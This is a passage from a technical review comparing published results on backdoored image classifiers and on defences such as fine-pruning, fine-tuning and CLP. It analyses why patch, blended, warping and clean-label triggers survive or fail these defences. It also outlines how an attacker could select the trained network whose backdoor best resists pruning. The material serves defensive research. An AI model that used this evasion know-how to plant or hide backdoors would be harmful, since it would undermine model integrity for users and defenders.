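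## Did the result hold when the same kinds of network were trained again?

Liu and colleagues trained each of their poisoned networks with one set of training settings. Other settings can produce a network of the same design and accuracy whose channels work differently, so the dormant backdoor channels reported in 2018 may have resulted from the settings they used. Veldanda and Garg, from the same university group, varied the learning rate, batch size, initial weights, image preprocessing and optimiser. In networks that had not been trained to evade pruning, they found sunglasses backdoors whose channels also activate on clean faces.

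*NNoculation* (Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports a second set of fine-pruning results that differ considerably from the first. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, who reported the original result, co-wrote this paper and so also reported cases where that result did not hold.

### What changed in the training

*NNoculation* lists the face network's old and new settings.

| | 2018 settings | New settings |
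|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | Adam | Adadelta |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 1 |
| Pixel values | Raw (0 to 255) | Divided by 255 (0 to 1) |

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam and Adadelta scale their steps differently, so the new learning rate doesn't mean training was a thousand times faster.

The poisoning also changed slightly. The 2018 attack added sunglasses to images of 180 chosen people, while an earlier version of *NNoculation* describes poisoning 10% of the training images. Veldanda and Garg don't report which change caused the different result.

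The scale of the pixel values is one plausible explanation. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, however large the gradient is. If all 48 weights in a first-layer filter move by 0.001 in the same direction, the filter's weighted sum over a mid-grey patch changes by about 6 with raw pixels (48 × 128 × 0.001), but only by about 0.02 when the pixels are divided by 255. Large jumps early in training could cause more dying ReLUs, so training on raw pixels might leave more idle channels that a backdoor could use. This is only a guess, but it shows how a setting unrelated to backdoors could affect which channels they end up in.

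The architecture of the face network probably stayed the same, which leaves the training as the main difference from 2018. The 2021 settings table lists DeepID, the face network of 2018, for the CIFAR-10 photographs and Network-in-Network for the faces, but the two entries have probably been swapped. Network-in-Network is an image classifier that slides small networks across the image in place of simple filters. The earlier version of the paper describes the face networks as DeepID and the CIFAR-10 network as Network-in-Network. *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection* (Fu, Veldanda and colleagues, 2020) also used Network-in-Network for CIFAR-10 networks with the same kind of trigger.

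### The activation plot and the pruning curve

Veldanda and Garg plotted each channel's average activation in the last pooling layer for clean faces and for faces with the sunglasses. Clean faces also activated the backdoor channels, which they had not done in the 2018 maps.

Their second plot shows clean accuracy and attack success as a defender prunes this network, and they conclude from it that the 2018 defence fails here. The earlier version of *NNoculation* gives figures for the same kind of test on three networks, with sunglasses, lipstick and Post-it triggers. It pruned them by 0% to 100% and compared them with networks repaired by its own defence. When the pruned networks were about as accurate on clean images as the repaired ones (roughly 90% to 96%), attack success was still between 99.4% and 99.98%. Clean accuracy had fallen to between 0% and 17.17% by the time attack success reached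 zero.

(The lipstick figure is odd. That attack worked only 91.46% of the time before pruning, so either pruning made it stronger or the reported range is wrong.)

These backdoors were at least as hard to prune as the one in the 2018 face network that was deliberately made to share neurons with normal behavior. That attack began to fail only once clean accuracy was below 23%. The test covered every amount of pruning, so the defense didn't fail because pruning stopped too early.

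The claim that backdoor channels are dormant is false for these networks. It is harder to tell whether they are separate from the channels used for clean faces, because the defender prunes the most active channels last, when clean accuracy has already collapsed. A better test would delete only the channels that respond most to the sunglasses and measure accuracy on clean faces.

Veldanda and colleagues come close to describing such a test. They write that in several networks clean and triggered inputs activated the same channels, and that pruning those channels caused large drops in clean accuracy that retraining couldn't recover. If losing those channels caused the drops, the backdoor wasn't separate from the channels needed for clean inputs. But the paper doesn't give figures for this, and the defender would normally have deleted all the quieter channels as well, which could also explain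 the drops.

### Nine backdoored networks

Veldanda and Garg then applied fine-pruning to nine networks. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Trigger | Images | Attacker's label | Clean accuracy, before → after | Attack success, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel pattern | Handwritten digits | The next digit | 97.76 → 97.60 | 95.91 → 57.35 |
| Fixed noise, with correct labels | Handwritten digits | 0 | 89.02 → 99.13 | 100 → 14.68 |
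| Yellow triangle and red square together | CIFAR-10 | One class | 87.71 → 88.26 | 99.90 → 99.62 |
| Post-it note | German traffic signs | One kind of sign | 95.46 → 94.58 | 99.82 → 99.69 |
| "Gotham" photo filter | German traffic signs | One kind of sign | 95.08 → 95.37 | 90.06 → 45.50 |
| Sunglasses | Faces | One person | 97.89 → 97.18 | 99.98 → 95.97 |
| Lipstick | Faces | One person | 97.19 → 97.86 | 91.51 → 90.53 |
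| Any of three: lipstick | Faces | One person for all three | 95.84 → 97.31 | 92.22 → 45.04 |
| Any of three: coloured eyebrows | | | | 92.24 → 64.71 |
| Any of three: sunglasses | | | | 100 → 94.94 |
| One of three: lipstick | Faces | A different person for each | 95.93 → 96.91 | 91.51 → 52.36 |
| One of three: coloured eyebrows | | | | 91.39 → 82.34 |
| One of three: sunglasses | | | | 100 → 0 |

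The triangle and square change the answer only when they appear together. The lipstick follows the mouth, so its shape and position vary from face to face. The last two networks each contain three backdoors, with a shared target in one network and separate targets in the other.

Veldanda and Garg count a defence as successful if it brings attack success below 20%, a threshold they call generous. Fine-pruning met it only in the network with the noise trigger.

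That success isn't very impressive, because the network was already faulty. An accuracy of 89% is very poor for handwritten digits. The noise attack is a clean-label attack, so the attacker adds the trigger to training images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct. If every zero in the training set carried the noise, the network would never have seen a clean zero and might fail on nearly all of them. Zeros make up 9.8% of the standard test set, which would account for almost the whole shortfall. Fine-tuning then supplied clean zeros, and accuracy rose by ten points. A customer who tested the network digit by digit would have noticed the problem without looking for a backdoor. Retraining on this scale may also have weakened the attack more than pruning did.

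The sunglasses appear in three of the networks, and after fine-pruning their attack success was 95.97%, 94.94% and 0%. The images came from the same collection of faces each time. In the network where the sunglasses backdoor vanished, the lipstick backdoor still worked on half of its images and the eyebrow backdoor on more than four-fifths. Whether fine-pruning removes a backdoor therefore doesn't depend only on the trigger, and one network can hold both a backdoor that it removes and others that it doesn't. (The networks differ in how many triggers they learned and which labels went with them, so this isn't a pure test of retraining.)

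Veldanda and Garg don't report how many channels they pruned. Clean accuracy rose in six of the nine networks, and the largest fall was 0.88 points. They may have pruned cautiously, or pruned heavily and restored the lost accuracy by fine-tuning. The difference matters because the 2018 attacks also survived until at least 68% of the layer had been pruned. The pruning test in *NNoculation* largely makes up for the missing information for sunglasses, lipstick and Post-it notes, but we can't tell from the table how heavily they pruned for the pair of shapes.

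Fu and colleagues provide indirect evidence about the trigger made of a triangle and a square. They trained a detector on the overall size of the features that a network extracts from clean images, then tested it on images with the trigger. It flagged all but 0.22% of these as unusual and no clean images. The trigger therefore has a large effect on the features, yet fine-pruning left attack success at 99.62% in what appears to be a very similar network. This would happen if the trigger worked by activating busy channels unusually strongly, but pruning too few channels would give the same score.

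The same detector missed every triggered face in two networks with lipstick, eyebrow and sunglasses triggers. In those networks the backdoor didn't noticeably change the overall size of the features, so backdoors that resist fine-pruning may work by more than one mechanism.

### The same faces, with more accuracy given up

The 2021 table starts from the same figures for the sunglasses and lipstick networks, but its fine-pruned versions are very different.

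| | Before | Fine-pruned, 2020 | Fine-pruned, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses: clean accuracy | 97.89% | 97.18% | 91.40% |
| Sunglasses: attack success | 99.98% | 95.97% | 30.12% |
| Lipstick: clean accuracy | 97.19% | 97.86% | 91.58% |
| Lipstick: attack success | 91.51% | 90.53% | 1.67% |

Fine-pruning now meets the 20% standard against lipstick and still fails against sunglasses, though it comes much closer. It lowers clean accuracy by 6.49 points in one network and 5.61 in the other.

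Neither paper gives the share of channels pruned or the retraining settings. Veldanda and colleagues write only that they did their best to optimise the competing defences. They may have pruned more channels, retrained more aggressively, or both.

Their remark about unrecoverable drops in accuracy suggests that they pruned more heavily. They may have deleted channels until the backdoor weakened, by which time clean accuracy had collapsed, and then retrained what was left. If some of the deleted channels had been important for recognising faces, accuracy would recover to around 91% rather than 97%. On this reading, the 2021 table is evidence that the backdoor and face recognition share channels, because pruning away the backdoor permanently damages face recognition.

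But retraining alone could also produce these numbers. The defence in *NNoculation* uses no pruning, and its first stage retrains the network at a high learning rate on clean images and noisy copies of them. The earlier version of the paper gives results for several learning rates, and those below are for copies with 10% of their pixels replaced by noise. The networks started with about 97% clean accuracy.

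| Learning rate | Sunglasses: clean accuracy | Sunglasses: attack success | Lipstick: clean accuracy | Lipstick: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.60% | 98.15% | 96.99% | 57.27% |
| 3 | 94.81% | 53.55% | 95.20% | 37.53% |
| 4.5 | 92.90% | 8.02% | not tested | not tested |
| 6 | 90.60% | 0% | 91.54% | 10.45% |
| 9 | not tested | not tested | 91.27% | 1.53% |

The last lipstick result is almost identical to the fine-pruned one from 2021 (1.67% attack success at 91.58% clean accuracy), but it didn't require deleting any channels. For sunglasses, a learning rate of 4.5 beat fine-pruning on both measures. The noise may have helped, so ordinary fine-tuning wouldn't necessarily do as well. Still, a defender willing to lose about six points of accuracy can remove most of either backdoor without knowing which channels carry it.

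The 2020 fine-pruning results, together with the pruning test, show that the defender can't remove these backdoors by deleting the channels that are inactive on clean faces. In the 2021 fine-pruning results, the lipstick attack almost disappeared while the network still recognised more than nine faces in ten, so a backdoor can fail without face recognition failing too. Partial overlap would fit both results, with some channels serving both the backdoor and face recognition, and enough others left for retraining to restore most of the lost accuracy.

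### How much accuracy is too much?

Whether fine-pruning counts as successful depends heavily on how much clean accuracy the defender will give up. By the 4% limit that Liu and colleagues used, both face networks in the 2021 table lost too much accuracy, while those in the 2020 table lost hardly any. The most useful result would be the attack success at a four-point loss of clean accuracy, which neither table includes.

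In the retraining results, accepting one more point of lost clean accuracy can greatly reduce attack success. With 10% noise, a defender who accepts a four-point loss on the sunglasses network has to stop at a learning rate of 3, and the attack still works more than half the time. If she accepts a five-point loss, she can use a learning rate of 4.5, and attack success falls to 8%.

With the six-point loss, the sunglasses network misidentified about four times as many clean faces after the 2021 fine-pruning as before it (8.60%, up from 2.11%). When Veldanda and colleagues give an example of choosing settings for their own defence, they consider only networks that lose up to three points.

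The defender's utility from the 2018 paper, clean accuracy minus attack success, would still be much higher for the 2021 version. For sunglasses, it is 0.01 in the 2020 table and 0.61 in the 2021 table. But this formula gives a point of attack success the same weight as a point of clean accuracy, which makes sense only if the defender is fairly sure that there is a backdoor and that someone will use it. If she is checking a network that probably has no backdoor, she sees the error rate quadruple and cannot measure any drop in attack success.

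### How common are networks like these?

Veldanda and Garg looked for networks that violate the 2018 assumption, but they don't report how many networks they trained or what share violated it. Their results show that ordinary training can produce backdoors in busy channels, but not that it usually does. They also searched for the settings that made the attacks most effective, so the nine networks aren't a random sample of what an attacker might produce.

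This matters less for security than for the question of where backdoors sit. An attacker can run the same search by poisoning the data in the usual way, training ten networks with different settings and pruning each one. She could then deliver whichever keeps its backdoor longest, without needing the decoy channels or lowered biases of the pruning-aware attack.

Networks trained with the 2018 settings provide weak, inconsistent evidence that the settings affect how a backdoor is stored. The earlier version of *NNoculation* includes a sunglasses network trained with Adam on raw pixels, which reached 97.71% clean accuracy and 100% attack success, close to the original. After noisy retraining, its attack success was 30.47%, compared with 8.48% for the network trained with Adadelta, at nearly the same clean accuracy. This fits the 2018 explanation, because a backdoor in dormant channels should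 resist retraining better. The lipstick networks don't show the same pattern. The network with the 2018 settings ended at 2.34% attack success and the other at 3.25%, although the first also lost more clean accuracy. Pruning these matched pairs, with several networks trained for each group of settings, would show much more directly how often the backdoor is in channels that are inactive on clean faces.

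## How do results differ between patch triggers and other triggers?

Attack success after fine-pruning ranges from near zero to almost 100%, partly because of the kind of trigger. Backdoors with a blended trigger nearly always survive, those with a warping trigger usually fail, and those with a patch trigger sometimes survive and sometimes fail. But most of these scores come from networks that the defender also retrained, so they are poor evidence about whether the backdoor used dormant channels.

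### Kinds of trigger

Later attacks use several alternatives to the patch.

- A blended trigger is a second picture, or a field of random noise, mixed faintly into the whole image.
- A warping trigger bends the image slightly and adds nothing to it.
- An input-specific trigger differs from one image to the next, usually because a second network generates it.
- A clean-label attack poisons only the attacker's own class, so every label stays correct.

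A clean-label attack can use a patch, because "clean-label" describes the training labels, not the look of the trigger. The label-consistent attack uses a patch and also distorts the poisoned images so that they are hard for the network to classify without the patch.

The attacks also differ in how much the attacker controls. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a library of attack and defence code, lists the patch, blended and label-consistent attacks as needing only poisoned data. It lists the warping attack and an input-specific attack called input-aware as needing control of training. In the warping attack, 10% of the training images get a warp and the attacker's label, and another 20% get a warp with added noise and the correct label (Abad, Tajalli and colleagues, *SoK*, 2023). If a warp and a patch get different scores, the cause may be this training procedure and not the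 trigger.

### The 2025 benchmark

Xu and colleagues tested twelve attacks on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. For most attacks, they poisoned 5% of the training images. The patch trigger was 3 × 3 pixels, less than 1% of the image, and the blended trigger was random noise at 20% strength. The table gives attack success for seven of the attacks.

| Attack | Before | After fine-pruning | After fine-tuning alone |
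|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (*BadNets*) | 100% | 71.71% | 43.96% |
| Blended | 100% | 99.99% | 99.61% |
| Warping | 99.37% | 4.60% | 0.99% |
| Input-aware | 97.10% | 1.22% | 2.16% |
| Label-consistent | 100% | 93.57% | 88.52% |
| DFST | 100% | 93.84% | 2.07% |
| DFBA | 100% | 0.03% | 10.10% |

(DFST trains the network not to rely on simple features of the trigger. DFBA is the hand-written backdoor with one unit per layer.)

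Fine-pruning reduced the success rates of the warping and input-aware attacks to a few per cent. Fine-tuning alone, which deletes nothing, did about as well, and slightly better against warping. Pruning may have removed both backdoors before retraining began, or it may have had no effect on them, so these results don't show whether the backdoors sat in dormant channels.

If anything, the fine-tuning scores are slight evidence against strict dormancy, because clean training can't change a channel that is inactive on every clean image, although later layers could still have learned to ignore it. Xu and colleagues suggest an explanation that doesn't involve dormancy, which is that a warp changes the pixels very little, so the network has to respond to it with especially influential features, and these separate triggered images from clean ones. Min and colleagues found that when triggered and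 clean images are well separated, retraining only the final layer can be enough to stop an attack.

High attack success after fine-pruning is more informative than low attack success. If pruning had cut off the trigger's signal, retraining on clean images would have had to rebuild the backdoor almost completely to produce a score of 99.99%. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024), Lin, Liu and colleagues set selected weights to zero until attack success was 0.00%, then fine-tuned on clean images. Attack success rose to 1.69% for a patch, 6.39% for a blended trigger and at most 7.6% for two others. Retraining therefore rebuilds some of the backdoor, but probably not enough to explain the scores above 70%, so pruning most likely left much of the backdoor in place in those networks.

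The backdoor may have survived because the defender pruned too little. Liu and colleagues' original backdoors all survived until more than two-thirds of the layer was pruned. Xu and colleagues don't report what share of the channels fine-pruning deleted, and their appendix only refers to BackdoorBench's default settings.

The library's selection rule is also unusual. According to the documentation for BackdoorBench's *defense.fp*, the code prunes channels in order of mean activation and saves the network with the largest gap between clean accuracy and attack success. Only someone with the trigger can measure that gap. If the 2025 runs used this rule, a real defender would do no better than the results in the table and might do worse.

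### Why one column can't be subtracted from the other

The gap between the last two columns doesn't measure the effect of pruning, because the two defences didn't apply the same retraining. Fine-pruning had 5% of the training data (2,500 images) and fine-tuning had 1% (500 images), yet fine-pruning left the DFST attack at 93.84%, while fine-tuning alone cut it to 2.07%. The retraining stage of fine-pruning must have been gentler, or pruning must have made it less effective.

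DFBA is a useful comparison because its backdoor certainly occupies few channels. Fine-pruning reduced the backdoor's success rate to 0.03%, consistent with the 2018 account of dormant channels, but fine-tuning alone reduced it to 10.10%, about chance level for ten classes. Even for a backdoor known to be this narrow, we can't tell from the fine-pruning result whether pruning removed it.

Other results in the same benchmark are more helpful, including one for CLP, the pruning method that Zheng and colleagues proposed in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*. CLP uses only the network's weights to find and delete channels that could amplify a change in their input unusually strongly. It uses no data, so it can't retrain anything. CLP reduced the DFBA attack's success rate to 9.57%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.99% to 88.96%, a difference of three test images in 10,000.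 This is good evidence that the DFBA backdoor is separate from the channels that clean images need.

Retraining had mixed effects on DFBA. Two defences that estimate triggers and retrain the network against them left the attack's success rate at 100%. The images used for retraining may have hardly activated the backdoor's path, but Xu and colleagues don't report the path's activations on clean images.

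### Choosing the channels differently

CLP also helps explain why blended and label-consistent backdoors resist fine-pruning. These backdoors may share channels with ordinary image recognition, in which case no pruning method could remove them without substantially reducing accuracy on clean images. Alternatively, they may have their own channels, but ranking channels by activity on clean images doesn't identify them.

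| Attack | Attack success after fine-pruning | Attack success after CLP | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after CLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 71.71% | 49.02% | 93.13% | 88.99% |
| Blended | 99.99% | 0.54% | 94.42% | 90.30% |
| Label-consistent | 93.57% | 0.38% | 94.31% | 90.96% |
| DFST | 93.84% | 3.53% | 95.23% | 92.43% |

Deleting channels without retraining removed the blended backdoor with a 4.1-point loss of clean accuracy and the label-consistent one with a 3.4-point loss. These losses are close to the 4% that Liu and colleagues allowed. Most of what the network needs for clean images therefore survived without the deleted channels, and in that sense was separate from these two backdoors. Fine-pruning must have failed because it ranked the channels badly or stopped too soon. The patch backdoor was the hardest of the four for CLP, although many researchers treat it as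 the easy case.

Lin and colleagues got much worse results from CLP, which left attack success rates of 77.50% for their patch attack and 99.74% for their blended attack. They used PreAct-ResNet18, a version of ResNet-18 that applies batch normalisation before each convolution instead of after it. They suspect CLP performs poorly there because its calculation covers only a convolution followed by batch normalisation. CLP's failure in their networks is therefore weak evidence about where those backdoors were.

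They also deleted whole channels using their own ranking. They trained a copy of the network to get clean images wrong, ranked the channels by how much their weights changed, and deleted them from the top of the list until attack success fell to 0.05% or less.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy once the attack was gone |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 91.32% | 69.53% |
| Blended | 93.47% | 76.13% |
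| Faint low-frequency pattern | 93.19% | 76.41% |
| Input-specific noise | 92.88% | 74.55% |

Removing the patch backdoor again lowered clean accuracy the most, by nearly 22 points. The stopping rule exaggerates these losses, so they are weaker evidence than they appear that backdoors and clean recognition share channels. A network with no backdoor and 93% accuracy mislabels 7% of images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, about 0.8% of images would get the attacker's label by chance. Lin and colleagues pruned until that rate fell to 0.05%, which probably meant deleting channels unrelated to the trigger.

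### Does the pattern repeat?

Lin and colleagues also ran fine-pruning and fine-tuning on eight attacks, with 10% of the training images poisoned. Both defences had clean data equal to 5% of the training set. The researchers repeated seven of the attacks on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The table gives attack success after each defence.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, fine-pruned | CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | Tiny ImageNet, fine-pruned | Tiny ImageNet, fine-tuned |
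|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (*BadNets*) | 57.13% | 1.48% | 99.99% | 0.09% |
| Patch (Trojan) | 71.17% | 5.99% | 8.82% | 0.50% |
| Blended | 99.26% | 96.11% | 95.94% | 97.73% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 98.97% | 78.44% | 95.25% | 94.87% |
| Input-specific noise (SSBA) | 83.50% | 74.79% | 88.87% | 91.57% |
| Input-aware | 0.04% | 1.72% | 62.92% | 1.65% |
| Warping | 1.09% | 17.10% | 3.94% | 0.19% |
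| Clean-label wave pattern (SIG) | 26.20% | 2.37% | not tested | not tested |

As before, blended triggers survive both fine-pruning and fine-tuning, while both defences remove warping triggers. The patch from *BadNets* again resists fine-pruning better than fine-tuning, this time by a wide margin and with equal data.

The Tiny ImageNet result for that patch is the strongest evidence against the idea that patch backdoors sit in quiet channels. Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy from 56.23% to 51.73%, more than the 2018 limit of four points, and the attack still worked 99.99% of the time. The Trojan attack, which uses the other patch, fell to 8.82% success on the same images under the same defence. Whether a trigger is a patch therefore doesn't predict much by itself, and neither does whether it is input-specific. On CIFAR-10, the input-aware attack almost vanished, while SSBA, which hides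 a different faint noise pattern in each image, still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

Pruning seems to have added to the effect of fine-tuning only against warping on CIFAR-10, where the attack success rate was 1.09% after fine-pruning and 17.10% after fine-tuning. On Tiny ImageNet and in the 2025 benchmark, fine-tuning left the lower rate. The 16-point gap on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence because each result is a single score and the retraining differed.

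The two comparisons conflict most over fine-tuning against the *BadNets* patch, which left attack success at 43.96% in one and 1.48% in the other. Lin and colleagues poisoned twice as many images, fine-tuned on five times as much clean data, and used a slightly different network. The share of poisoned images appears to matter. When Wu and colleagues varied it from 0.1% to 10% on CIFAR-10, attack success after fine-tuning or fine-pruning tended to rise at first and then drop sharply, so a heavily poisoned network can be easier to clean than a moderately poisoned one.

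Like Zhu and colleagues, they attribute this to how well the network already fits clean data. In their example, a network with 5% poisoning classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly before the defence. A network with 10% poisoning classified 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed its activations much more.

That example is a special case, however. It uses the label-consistent attack and poisons 10% of CIFAR-10, which is every image in the attacker's class, so the network never sees a clean image of that class. This may explain most of the seven-point drop, and the same thing may have happened with the zeros in Veldanda and Garg's digit network. The SIG attack in the table above has the same problem. Its network had only 84.48% clean accuracy before any defence, and fine-tuning raised this to 90.80%. An attack that also relabels images from other classes leaves many clean examples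 of the attacker's class, so this explanation may not apply to the *BadNets* patch.

*BackdoorBench* partly supports the view that patches are easy to remove. Most of the 16 defences coped well with the *BadNets* patch, but most did badly against the blended trigger on all four datasets. These results are about defences in general, not pruning in particular. Xu and colleagues found fine-pruning the weakest of the four pruning methods they tested, which they expected because it follows ordinary pruning practice and isn't tailored to backdoors.

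### An experiment that varied the amount of pruning

Abad and colleagues had earlier tested fine-pruning on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. They pruned each network at a range of rates and retrained it for a tenth of the original number of epochs each time. The score at a pruning rate of 0% therefore measures the effect of fine-tuning alone, and the scores at higher rates show the effect of more pruning under the same retraining schedule. This is a better design than comparing two separate defences.

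The patch trigger was a green square in the centre of the image, covering 8% of its width and height. Pruning 90% of the neurons almost eliminated its backdoor, with no noticeable loss of clean accuracy. The warping and SSBA attacks had already collapsed before any neurons were pruned, and their success rates stayed around 10% as pruning increased, so pruning can't be the reason they failed.

The patch result suggests that pruning helped, but it doesn't separate the effect of pruning from that of retraining. A network that has lost 90% of its neurons makes more errors on clean images, so the same two epochs of retraining change its weights more. Abad and colleagues also describe fine-pruning as deleting the most "active" neurons, which is the reverse of the 2018 method. This could be a mistake in the description, but if they did prune that way, their result isn't evidence about dormant channels.

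Their networks are also unusual because most of the layers were frozen after training on a large collection of photographs. In VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, training on poisoned data could change only the final layer and the batch normalisation, and in AlexNet only the fully connected layers. No convolutional filter could turn into a new trigger detector, so the backdoor had to use existing filters. Some of those may have been mostly inactive on CIFAR-10 images and sensitive to green squares, but the poisoned data didn't create them.

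This may also be why the subtler attacks were fragile. Even before any defence, warping succeeded at most 59% of the time and SSBA at most 90%, compared with 99% for the patch. Filters trained on ordinary photographs would not be expected to respond much to a slight warp. When Lin and colleagues trained SSBA into the whole network, with five times the share of poisoned images, the attack still succeeded 74.79% of the time after fine-tuning. The two results are compatible if the kind of backdoor SSBA produces depends on how the network is trained.

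### Pruning alone in spiking networks

*Temporal Poisoning* (July 2026) reports pruning results without retraining, so they isolate the effect of deleting the least active units. But it uses spiking networks, which work differently from the other networks discussed so far.

A unit in an ordinary network computes one output from its current input. A spiking unit receives input over a series of time steps and keeps a running total, called its membrane potential, which leaks away between steps:

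$$H_t = \beta V_{t-1} + X_t$$

Here $X_t$ is the new input, $V_{t-1}$ is the potential left from the previous step, and $\beta$ is the fraction of that potential that doesn't leak. If $H_t$ exceeds a threshold, the unit fires a pulse and resets. Otherwise it carries the potential forward. For pruning, its activation is the share of steps on which it fires.

The timing of the input matters as well as the amount. Suppose the threshold is 1 and half the potential leaks away at each step. Two inputs of 0.6 in the same step add up to 1.2, and the unit fires. If they arrive two steps apart, only 0.15 of the first remains when the second arrives, and the total of 0.75 is below the threshold.

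The attack uses data from cameras that record each change in brightness at a pixel as a separate event, and its trigger alters only the timing of these events. One version moves all the events in a recording into one of 16 time steps. Adding up the events at each pixel gives exactly the same picture with or without the trigger, so it is about as different from a patch as a trigger can be.

The defence pruned the last spiking layer before the output, again with clean accuracy allowed to fall by at most four points. The table gives the drop in attack success as a fraction, so 0.28 means 28 percentage points. Each figure is an average over three training runs, with its standard error.

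| Dataset | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Hand gestures | 0.25 ± 0.14 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 0.12 ± 0.11 | 0.28 ± 0.27 |

Pruning had no effect on three of the six combinations. The paper attributes the two largest drops to the random seed. But when the standard error over three runs is almost as large as the mean, nearly all of the drop must come from one run, provided the attack didn't get stronger in the others. For the average drop of 0.28, attack success would have fallen by about 0.8 in one network and hardly at all in the other two. Pruning may therefore have removed most of the backdoor in that one network. The dependence on training that Veldanda and Garg found in face networks may exist here too.

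The results fit the paper's explanation that a clean-label attack forces the network to encode the trigger in neurons it already uses for clean inputs, but they don't test it. They show that most of these backdoors didn't depend on the least active neurons. They don't show whether the network needed the backdoors' neurons to recognize clean inputs.

Correct labels are also a doubtful cause. Among the clean-label attacks on ordinary networks, the label-consistent attack still had a 93.57% success rate after fine-pruning, while SIG's fell to 26.20%. Fine-pruning cleaned only one of Veldanda and Garg's nine networks to their standard, and that network had a clean-label backdoor. In the spiking networks, the trigger rearranges the whole input without adding anything, which might by itself lead the network to use units that clean recordings also activate. The pruned layer differs too. In the convolutional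 networks, it comes after a fully connected layer, so the defence deleted single units rather than channels.

### Does pruning alone remove many patch backdoors?

No, at least not when the defender deletes the quietest channels first. The table lists patch-trigger results for pruning alone and excludes backdoors that the attacker built to resist it.

| Trigger | Source | Attack success after pruning alone |
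|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | Liu and colleagues | 0% |
| Post-it note | Liu and colleagues | 35% (untargeted) |
| Sunglasses, lipstick and Post-it note, in three networks | Veldanda and colleagues | 99.4% to 99.98% |
| Small patch on CIFAR-10 | Zhu and colleagues | 97.22% |

Pruning removed one of six patch backdoors, weakened another and left four almost untouched. The backdoor it removed used the same kind of trigger and the same face dataset as one of the failures. Six networks are too few to estimate how often pruning works, but these results don't support the word "many".

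There is even less evidence for other triggers. Pruning alone greatly weakened the backdoor triggered by a noise pattern in the 2018 speech network, but not the one triggered by the blended pattern that Zhu and colleagues tested. For warping and input-aware triggers, Xu and colleagues and Lin and colleagues report fine-pruning scores only after retraining, so those low scores don't show the effect of pruning alone.

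The claim is more defensible for pruning methods that don't rank channels by clean activity. Wu and Wang's method, which looks for channels that are sensitive to perturbation, cut the success rate of the *BadNets* patch attack to 1.06% in the 2025 benchmark and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. In Lin and colleagues' networks, it cut the BadNets success rate to 5.91% on CIFAR-10 and 7.74% on Tiny ImageNet, but left that of their other patch attack, Trojan, at 46.27% on CIFAR-10.
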